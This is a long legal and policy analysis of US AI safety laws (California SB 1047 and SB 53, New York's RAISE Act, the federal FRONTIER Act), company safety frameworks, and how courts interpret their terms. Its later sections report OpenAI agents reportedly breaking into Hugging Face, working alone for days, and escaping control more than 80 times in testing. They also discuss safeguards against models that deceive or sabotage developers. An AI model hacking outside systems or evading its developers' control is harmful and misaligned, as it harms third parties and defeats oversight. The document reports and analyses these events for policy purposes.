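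- The wider ban would have stayed if the usage hadn't changed.

The third is the hardest to establish. If the dam owners threatened to leave the state, and legislators would have given way no matter what engineers meant by "severe hazard", then the new usage was a coincidence or an excuse. Nobody can rerun a negotiation to find out, but there is sometimes a close substitute, such as a bill that legislators had already passed before someone demanded changes to it.

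The claim that political bargaining changed the duties has to be tested in the same way as the claim that changed words did. A company's letter is evidence of influence if it came before the amendment and the drafters responded to it, but the drafters might have made the same change without it.

### The letters on SB 1047

Technology companies campaigned hard against SB 1047. OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbyists registered on the bill, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent letters of concern to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles.

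Anthropic's letter is the most useful evidence because it lists the company's requests in detail. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sets standards for safety plans and sues companies that fall short even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new a field for this and that the state might be wrong about what works. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to share liability if a bad plan led to a catastrophe.

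| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | No: plans had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Mostly: the law lists subjects to cover but sets no minimum safeguards |
| Limit penalties where no harm has occurred | Yes: penalties required harm or an imminent risk | Mostly: penalties are for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and broken commitments |
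| After a catastrophe, let the quality of the plan help decide whether the company took reasonable care | Yes | No: the law has no duty of reasonable care |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, though a supervisory board remained | Yes |
| Drop the rule that cloud providers must check their customers | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes, with 24 hours in an emergency |
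| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Yes |

The August amendments followed within a month. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* attributes the limit on lawsuits before a catastrophe to Anthropic, and quotes Wiener as saying the changes addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, also explained several amendments as responses to complaints. For instance, the new limit on penalties was meant to avoid "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement", and the Frontier Model Division was removed because people worried about overhead.

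For SB 1047, bargaining meets the first two tests because the requests came before the amendments and the people responsible for the bill cited those requests. The third test is less certain, since Calvin defended the switch from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" on its merits, and the drafters might have made it without any pressure. But they chose "reasonable care" because courts had long given it a settled meaning, so drift in the phrase's meaning is an unlikely explanation for the switch.

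Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended SB 1047 was "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but wasn't certain. SB 53 later included several requested changes that legislators had rejected for SB 1047. It also left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered to accept, so on that point it required less of developers than Anthropic had proposed.

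Anthropic made one argument about meaning when it called the parts of the bill it supported the "safety core" and put other provisions outside it, including a rule on uniform prices for computing. The August amendments removed the pricing rule. Calvin attributes this to start-ups and larger companies that feared unintended consequences, and doesn't mention any view of what "safety" covers.

In its letter, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of biological and nuclear weapons as a matter of national security, while states could deal with biased hiring and deepfakes. Under this argument, classifying a danger as "national security" would have left California no role in regulating it. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California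 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

### The veto and its reasons

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Newsom vetoed it a month later, after what Brice called an "intense lobbying campaign" by the industry (*California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024).

The veto message from Newsom (2024) gives four main objections:

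- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous or more so. This could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
- It didn't rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

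None of these is about the meaning of "critical harm" or "safety". Brice described the bill as aimed at "the most existential threats", and Representative Lofgren had made a similar complaint, but the word "existential" does not appear in Newsom's message. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that the state had no role in national security. The message contains no evidence that opponents' talk of existential risk turned him against the bill.

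One trace of their vocabulary is the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren used it to describe rules she supported, in the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published. Seven weeks later, Newsom used the same words to praise the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. His staff may have read her letter, or both may have taken the phrase from elsewhere. Lofgren used "demonstrable" to contrast discrimination and misinformation with hypothetical catastrophes, while Newsom used it for national security risks, so the wording may have been repeated without its original meaning.

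Two of the four objections in Newsom's veto message apply about as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later, as they did to SB 1047. SB 53 still excludes smaller models, however dangerous, and still takes no account of where people use a model. The biggest change was that the duties became much lighter, and the state now had an expert report to cite. Newsom may have cared more about the burden on companies than his veto message suggests. A kinder reading is that a crude threshold does less damage when it only determines who has to publish documents.

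### SB 53 and "opposition concerns"

The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". These include cuts to audits, penalties and coverage, a ban on local rules for frontier models, and narrower definitions. By the committee's account, the definitions could change even if people kept using the words in the same way.

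The committee explains the changes as a whole and doesn't match each one to the group that asked for it. It had approved the earlier version 10–0, so the bill didn't need the concessions to win the committee's support. Legislators may have been thinking of the governor, who had vetoed the previous bill, but that isn't stated in the analysis.

Opponents did not get everything they wanted either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. They also complained that the bill focused on large developers when a small company could build a dangerous model, and quoted the report Newsom had commissioned to support this point.

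The trade groups did raise one question of meaning. They called "specific and substantial danger", a phrase in the whistleblower rules, "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. They objected that the phrase was vague but didn't suggest that its meaning had changed. The legislature kept the phrase.

### New York's negotiation

New York comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, so the text shows what the duties would have been if Governor Hochul had signed it unchanged.

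Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. For a time the governor treated this as a best offer, and the legislators wouldn't accept it. They eventually agreed to use California's text as the base and won several changes to it:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Hochul had proposed 15 days.
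- They must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, without waiting until they are sure.
- Their safety plans must explain in "detail" how they will "handle" risks. In California, a developer describes how it "approaches" them.
- A new state office will oversee developers, with broader authority than California provides.

The legislators lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost the spending threshold, which would have covered start-ups with little revenue and some Chinese developers.

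This is the best evidence for bargaining in any of the three states, because it comes close to passing the third test. Without Hochul's demand, the ban would have become law. It is weaker evidence of why Hochul made that demand. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, said that legislators had fought back against "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". But he was defending a compromise, and Route Fifty doesn't report what companies said to the governor in private.

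Bargaining is often about words, and legislators fought over these ordinary, undefined verbs because they set the duty. A company could describe how it "approaches" the risk of a stolen model by saying that it takes security seriously. Explaining in detail how it will "handle" the risk should require it to name actual measures. The term "catastrophic risk" was in both Hochul's first offer and the final agreement.

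### Labels, duties and coverage compared

Texts that use the same terms can impose different duties, so the terms alone do not determine the duties. Hochul's offer and the final agreement are a good test because they came from the same state and the same negotiation. Both used California's vocabulary, but the offer set a deadline of 15 days and the final agreement set one of 72 hours. The gap is wider across states, since Illinois attached an audit to definitions that California and New York use without one.

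A duty can also stay the same when the term for the risk changes. New York's bill required reports within 72 hours when it referred to "critical harm", and the law still does now that it refers to "catastrophic risk". But the deadline would have been dropped if legislators hadn't bargained to keep it.

In June 2024, SB 1047 kept the term "covered model" but narrowed what it covered by adding a test of training cost. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill, but the post offers no evidence of who asked for the change. Mowshowitz expected little practical effect at first, because most of the models removed could have claimed an exemption anyway. He thought the change was mainly useful for showing doubters that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies, which is a plausible account of its purpose.

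The new definition still left it unclear which models the bill covered. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. If the lower figure was right, the cost test already excluded some models that passed the compute test.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the term a law uses determines the duties it imposes. They provide much less evidence about the period before drafting, when researchers' ideas could have influenced which dangers legislators worried about.

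### Where researchers' meanings may have mattered

One passage in the committee's analysis of SB 53 links a researchers' concept directly to a legal definition. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee quoted this advice and wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end". It explained that a search engine can lead someone to papers on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine those papers into instructions.

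This meets the second test, since the drafters' own committee cited the concept. The other two tests are harder to meet. Researchers gave legislators a good argument for the definition, but SB 1047 had contained much the same idea a year earlier, when it counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Companies also wanted the definition, and the committee listed SB 53's exemption for public information among the concessions to opponents.

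The EU's Code of Practice is a stronger case, because its four specified risks match dangers that researchers had singled out well before, and its drafters looked to major international reports. The third test is again hard to meet, since large-scale discrimination might have been removed from the list only because a model's developer can't easily assess it.

### Whether vocabulary limits the bargain

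Someone who thinks meaning shapes law could accept all of this and still object that the meaning of a term affects which proposals negotiators think of in the first place. If everyone in the room understands "AI safety" as companies testing their own models for catastrophic risks, they will negotiate over deadlines and audits, and nobody will propose a limit on how many models a company may build. The record would then show only bargaining, even though most of the options were never considered because of how the negotiators understood the term.

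California's working group gives this objection some support. Bommasani and colleagues took Newsom's request to be about frontier models, so they left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental cost of data centres. They recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party assessment and a system for reporting incidents. They didn't take positions on particular bills, so they neither supported nor opposed a ban on risky releases. SB 53 covers most of these topics and has no such ban.

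But most of the list was older than the report. SB 1047 already included published protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and audits. Companies had also been writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as turning those commitments into law. That existing practice could explain the list at least as well as the report's vocabulary does. New York's legislature also passed a ban in the same month the working group published its final report, so talk of frontier models did not rule one out.

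The group's slogan was "trust but verify", and Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone can't fully understand their models' dangers. Legislators dropped the audits, although the committee acknowledged that they had matched the group's emphasis. Anthropic then praised SB 53 for putting "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. The slogan stayed in use after most of what it stood for had been dropped, so it can't have restricted the bargain very much.

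Washington's shift on AI policy after April 2026 is even harder to explain by changes in vocabulary. Bullock dates the shift to the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Before then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state laws. Afterwards, officials set up voluntary testing, and some considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for new drugs. In June, export controls on Fable 5 in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

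The new development in April was a model that could do the things officials had doubted were possible. The phrase "national security" may also have helped make regulation acceptable to people who disliked "AI safety", but it had been available all along, and officials had dismissed the danger under that name too.

Bargaining also shaped the duties in a draft bill in Congress. Representative Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to Bullock. Representative Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos's abilities were the motivation. In exchange, Trahan got audits and federal minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks. Their draft borrowed California's vocabulary but set much heavier duties than California's law. Copying the definitions probably left them more time to negotiate the override and the audits.

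## Who decides what the terms mean once a law is in force

Once a law is in force, companies, officials and judges have to apply its terms to particular models and events. California's SB 53 leaves much of this work to companies. A large developer must write, publish and comply with its own frontier AI framework. Breaking a promise in the framework violates state law, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

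### How a company's wording becomes its duty

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release any model scoring above 80 on its hacking test until an outside expert has approved the safeguards. If it then releases a model that scores 85 without that approval, it violates SB 53, even though the law doesn't mention the test or require an outside expert. If the developer had promised only to "consider" asking an expert, the same release could have been legal.

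The developer can also rewrite the promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. The developer could raise the limit to 90 in March and release the model in April. The March change presumably wouldn't excuse a release in February, when the old limit still applied.

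The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar 30-day rule but leaves companies less freedom, because federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Each large developer's yearly auditor would also have to describe any material departure from the framework and the company's reasons for it, and would often be the first outsider to decide what an unclear promise meant. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so ten days could cost up to $10 million.

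### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, shows how much a revision can change. OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI announced that it had reduced its risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and would handle the risks of AI persuasion outside the framework. It also split the older category "model autonomy". AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. A model's ability to act alone for long periods became a "research" category, which OpenAI would study further before deciding how it should affect most safeguards.

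The revised framework also reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model could help someone kill 200 people in one attack, the danger could be catastrophic under SB 53 but not severe under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but it set its thresholds with the larger ones in mind.

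Anthropic made a more controversial revision in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. It dropped its unilateral commitments, in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The organisers of a critical public statement cited this decision against the company that November. If the commitments were part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company had to honour them until it changed the text, and then had to publish its reasons. If they were only in a separate voluntary policy, SB 53's rule on revisions didn't apply. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to keep the commitments in either case.

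Companies can keep a legal framework separate from a better-known safety policy. OpenAI does this with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose language is much closer to the statutes. The framework defines "loss of control" as the inability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the wording of the EU's Code of Practice. The definition also covers a model evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These additions closely follow California's definition of catastrophic risk.

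SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI has created its own definition by combining a European one with a Californian one. That definition could determine what OpenAI has promised to do, but it doesn't bind a court interpreting the same phrase in the statute.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

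The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI will require. These include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", which means heavy use inside the company. The misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

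| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must have the safeguards | Whenever a model is High in cybersecurity and in large-scale internal use | Only when such a model is also capable of "long-range autonomy" |
| Support in the table | The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy | The risk column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" autonomy |
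| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Required | Not required, because OpenAI found no evidence of long-range autonomy |

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It gave its intended meaning and promised to make that meaning clearer in later versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

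The text seems to support the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI set out its commitments in the safeguards column, and a condition that limits a commitment would normally appear beside it. Another table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only when both conditions were met, it would add little to that rule.

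Zach Stein-Perlman had also read the row without the extra condition, at least in passing, ten months before the dispute. In April 2025, his *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. A model that can write an attack but loses track of its plan after ten minutes is much less likely to sabotage a laboratory than one that can work alone for days, so a company could reasonably want the safeguards only for the second kind of model. But OpenAI explained this when it released the model, not when it published the promise.

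Whether OpenAI kept its promise probably depends on whether the framework's wording required the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's activity afterwards, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. So if the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI probably didn't have all of them.

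Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody has to decide whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This weakens OpenAI's conclusion, though it doesn't prove that the model could carry out a whole attack alone.

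OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the case reached a court, two legal principles would conflict, because under SB 53 the company that wrote the rule is also the one facing the penalty. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish someone under an unclear rule.

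Each solution would affect how companies write their frameworks. If courts interpreted vague promises in companies' favor, a vague promise would be safer than a clear one. Companies might promise less if courts interpreted vague promises against them, since SB 53 sets no minimum level of safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little beyond following a plan the company chooses.

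SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith covers what a company says about its compliance, not its separate duty to comply. OpenAI could therefore have violated the act even if it honestly believed that it was following its framework.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was "critical"

A second argument about the framework's wording followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models had crossed the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

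A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the attack but that "all severity levels" could be disputed, since it wasn't clear that the agents had used the most severe kind of flaw. But that phrase applies only to the first route. Under the second, the dispute would be over whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

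The February argument about autonomy would have been less useful to OpenAI in July, because the agents reportedly worked alone for days. OpenAI later described its safeguards for Astra, a more capable model, as a response to critical cyber capabilities. They include monitoring that can interrupt dangerous activity during training and evaluation, which is a much stronger safeguard than checking afterwards.

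It is also uncertain which of these promises SB 53 enforces. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July the Preparedness Framework was described as "a voluntary commitment". Both descriptions can be partly right, since a company can make a promise voluntarily and then have a legal duty to keep it. But if the Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking the Preparedness Framework would violate that duty only if the Frontier Governance Framework incorporates it.

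In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that stricter rules would also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### Officials who can recommend, and officials who can only raise

Companies interpret their own frameworks, but they can't change the compute threshold that brings them under the law. California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave officials very different powers over that threshold.

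| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official or agency | Department of Technology | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power over the compute threshold | Recommend a change to the legislature | Change it by regulation |
| Direction | Up or down | Up only |
| Timetable | Every year, starting by January 1, 2027 | A review at least every two years |
| When a change takes effect | If the legislature amends the law | At least 180 days after the final regulation |

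California's department can recommend a lower threshold, but the change takes effect only if legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can determine in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore influence California's even if Congress left state law in place.

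The Under Secretary could change the thresholds without new legislation, but only to cover fewer models or companies. This limit is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the thresholds cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Act also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold and so cover more models.

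The one-way power also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the Under Secretary finds in 2028 that models trained with less than 3 × 10^26 operations are harmless, and raises the threshold to that figure. A year later, a new training method lets a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations do what used to take 6 × 10^26. The law would have covered this model under the original threshold of 10^26, but doesn't under the new one. The Under Secretary probably couldn't lower the threshold again, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

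There is still a reasonable case for allowing only increases. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will train large models that are no longer near the frontier, and raising the threshold would spare them needless work. If an official could lower it, companies that Congress never meant to regulate might have expensive duties. Drafters who worried about this could have let the official lower the threshold to a fixed minimum, such as 10^25 operations. The official could then have responded to better algorithms without regulating every small developer.

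The July text also has a drafting error in this section. It lets the Under Secretary raise the compute figure in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered definitions and no subsection (l). The drafters presumably meant definition 12, "frontier model", since *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. Judges can usually correct an error this obvious, but they have a harder task when the text is accurate and a defined term covers something that nobody would ordinarily call by that name.

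### How American judges read defined terms

When a law defines a term, courts usually apply that definition even if it differs from the ordinary meaning. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Paul Somers, who lost his job after reporting suspected violations of securities law to his company's senior managers. He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law on which he relied, defined a "whistleblower" as someone who reported a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The justices unanimously held that the act's protection against retaliation did not cover Somers because he hadn't gone to the commission before he was dismissed.

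*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the best-known case in which a label influenced how the court read its definition. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implemented the chemical weapons treaty. That law defined a chemical weapon to include almost any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless someone has it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose.

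The definition, read literally, covered what Bond had done, but six justices held that the law did not apply, partly because people would not ordinarily call this attack chemical warfare. They wrote that judges could consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term when it conflicts with how much the definition covers. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition was clear and that the court should not narrow it, though he would have ruled for Bond on constitutional grounds.

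*Bond* is weaker support for labels than it may appear. The justices were mainly concerned that the prosecutors' reading would turn many local assaults into federal crimes and intrude on the states' powers, so they required Congress to say clearly that it intended this. A California law on California companies doesn't raise that problem, and California's courts have their own methods of interpretation.

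Suppose an unsupervised AI model steals $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency from an investment fund, and insurers cover the whole loss. The developer could cite *Bond* and argue that an insured theft isn't a "catastrophe". A court would probably follow *Digital Realty* instead, because California's legislators listed theft and set a threshold of $1 billion.

The label is more likely to matter for undefined words inside a definition. In *Johnson v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that "physical force" in a definition of "violent felony" meant *violent* force, so a slight unwanted touch was not enough. It based this partly on the word "violent" in the label. A lawyer could use "catastrophic" the same way to argue about which probability is "material" or which injuries are "serious" under SB 53. The label "reportable risk" would support such an argument less. This is the clearest way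 the choice of label alone could change a developer's duties, though no court has to accept the argument.

### Words keep the meaning they had at enactment

The Supreme Court generally gives undefined words the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed the law. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), it considered whether a 1937 tax on railway workers' "money remuneration" applied to stock options. The majority looked at how people used "money" in the 1930s and concluded that it didn't include stock.

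If courts apply this rule to SB 53, "loss of control" will keep the meaning it had in September 2025. Even if researchers later used the phrase for any model that ignores an instruction, the duty to report incidents would not expand. Outside usage can therefore affect an undefined term much more before the legislature acts than afterwards. The court in *Wisconsin Central* also recognised that a fixed meaning can apply to new things, so SB 53 could still cover a kind of escape that nobody had imagined in 2025.

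The rule is harder to apply to a term as new as "loss of control". A judge interpreting "money" in a 1937 law can consult many dictionaries, but the specialised sense of "loss of control" had a short history in 2025. To find out what informed people meant by it, a judge could look to the EU's Code of Practice, published two months before Newsom signed SB 53, or to companies' frameworks from that year. Relying on the frameworks could give developers some influence over the meaning of the statute as well as of their own promises.

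The same reasoning might count against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI published the disputed row in April 2025 and explained its intended meaning only in February 2026. A judge who treated the framework like a statute would ask how readers would have understood it when OpenAI published it. But SB 53 doesn't say courts should treat frameworks this way.

### Less weight for agencies' readings

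Before 2024, federal judges often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have interpreted it differently. This practice was named after *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still learn from an agency's experience.

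Congress can still give an agency the power to fill in the details of a term. The FRONTIER Act does this by requiring the Under Secretary to establish criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. A court would check that the criteria were within the power Congress granted and that the agency had reasoned properly, but it wouldn't simply replace them with its own.

The bill doesn't give the Under Secretary the same explicit power over "loss of control". If the Under Secretary said the phrase covers a model that ignores one instruction for ten minutes, a developer could challenge that in court. The judge would now look for the best reading of the phrase, whereas before *Loper Bright* the judge might have asked only whether the Under Secretary's interpretation was reasonable. Drafters who want officials to keep the term up to date would therefore do better to say so in the bill.

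Courts didn't always defer to agencies even under *Chevron*. In *Digital Realty*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had issued a rule protecting employees who reported misconduct only to their managers. The Supreme Court gave the rule no deference because it found the statutory definition clear. *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts reviewing federal agencies, so it doesn't bind California's judges when they interpret SB 53.

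### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names only the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities stop a public nuisance. It does not name SB 53.

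Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. The Hugging Face hack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

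Neither law requires the state to prove a "catastrophic risk" or a "critical safety incident". To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. To prove a fraudulent practice, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Judges have interpreted these standards for decades in cases unrelated to AI.

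SB 53's definitions fit the attack poorly. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused no reported injuries. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Bonta uses "loss of control" much more broadly, alleging that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The July FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report any such loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was injured.

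Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, whose ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other laws. He could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 by departing from its framework. His allegation in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" could support that argument, but he can also use it to support the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. For that claim, the court would ask how the public was likely to understand the assurances. It wouldn't need to decide which document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, or what OpenAI privately intended its words to mean.

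Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single violation. But he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants court orders to end the practices and remove the nuisance. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its tests isolated from the internet, a safeguard that SB 53 leaves to the company's framework. California's legislators dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risks when they wrote SB 53, but the much older law of nuisance may let a court impose a similar limit after the fact.

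The court has not decided whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance or whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive. If it rules only on those issues, it will not settle what "loss of control" means in SB 53 or whether a developer's later explanation can resolve an ambiguity in its framework. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but it need not address these last two questions, because its required review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers.
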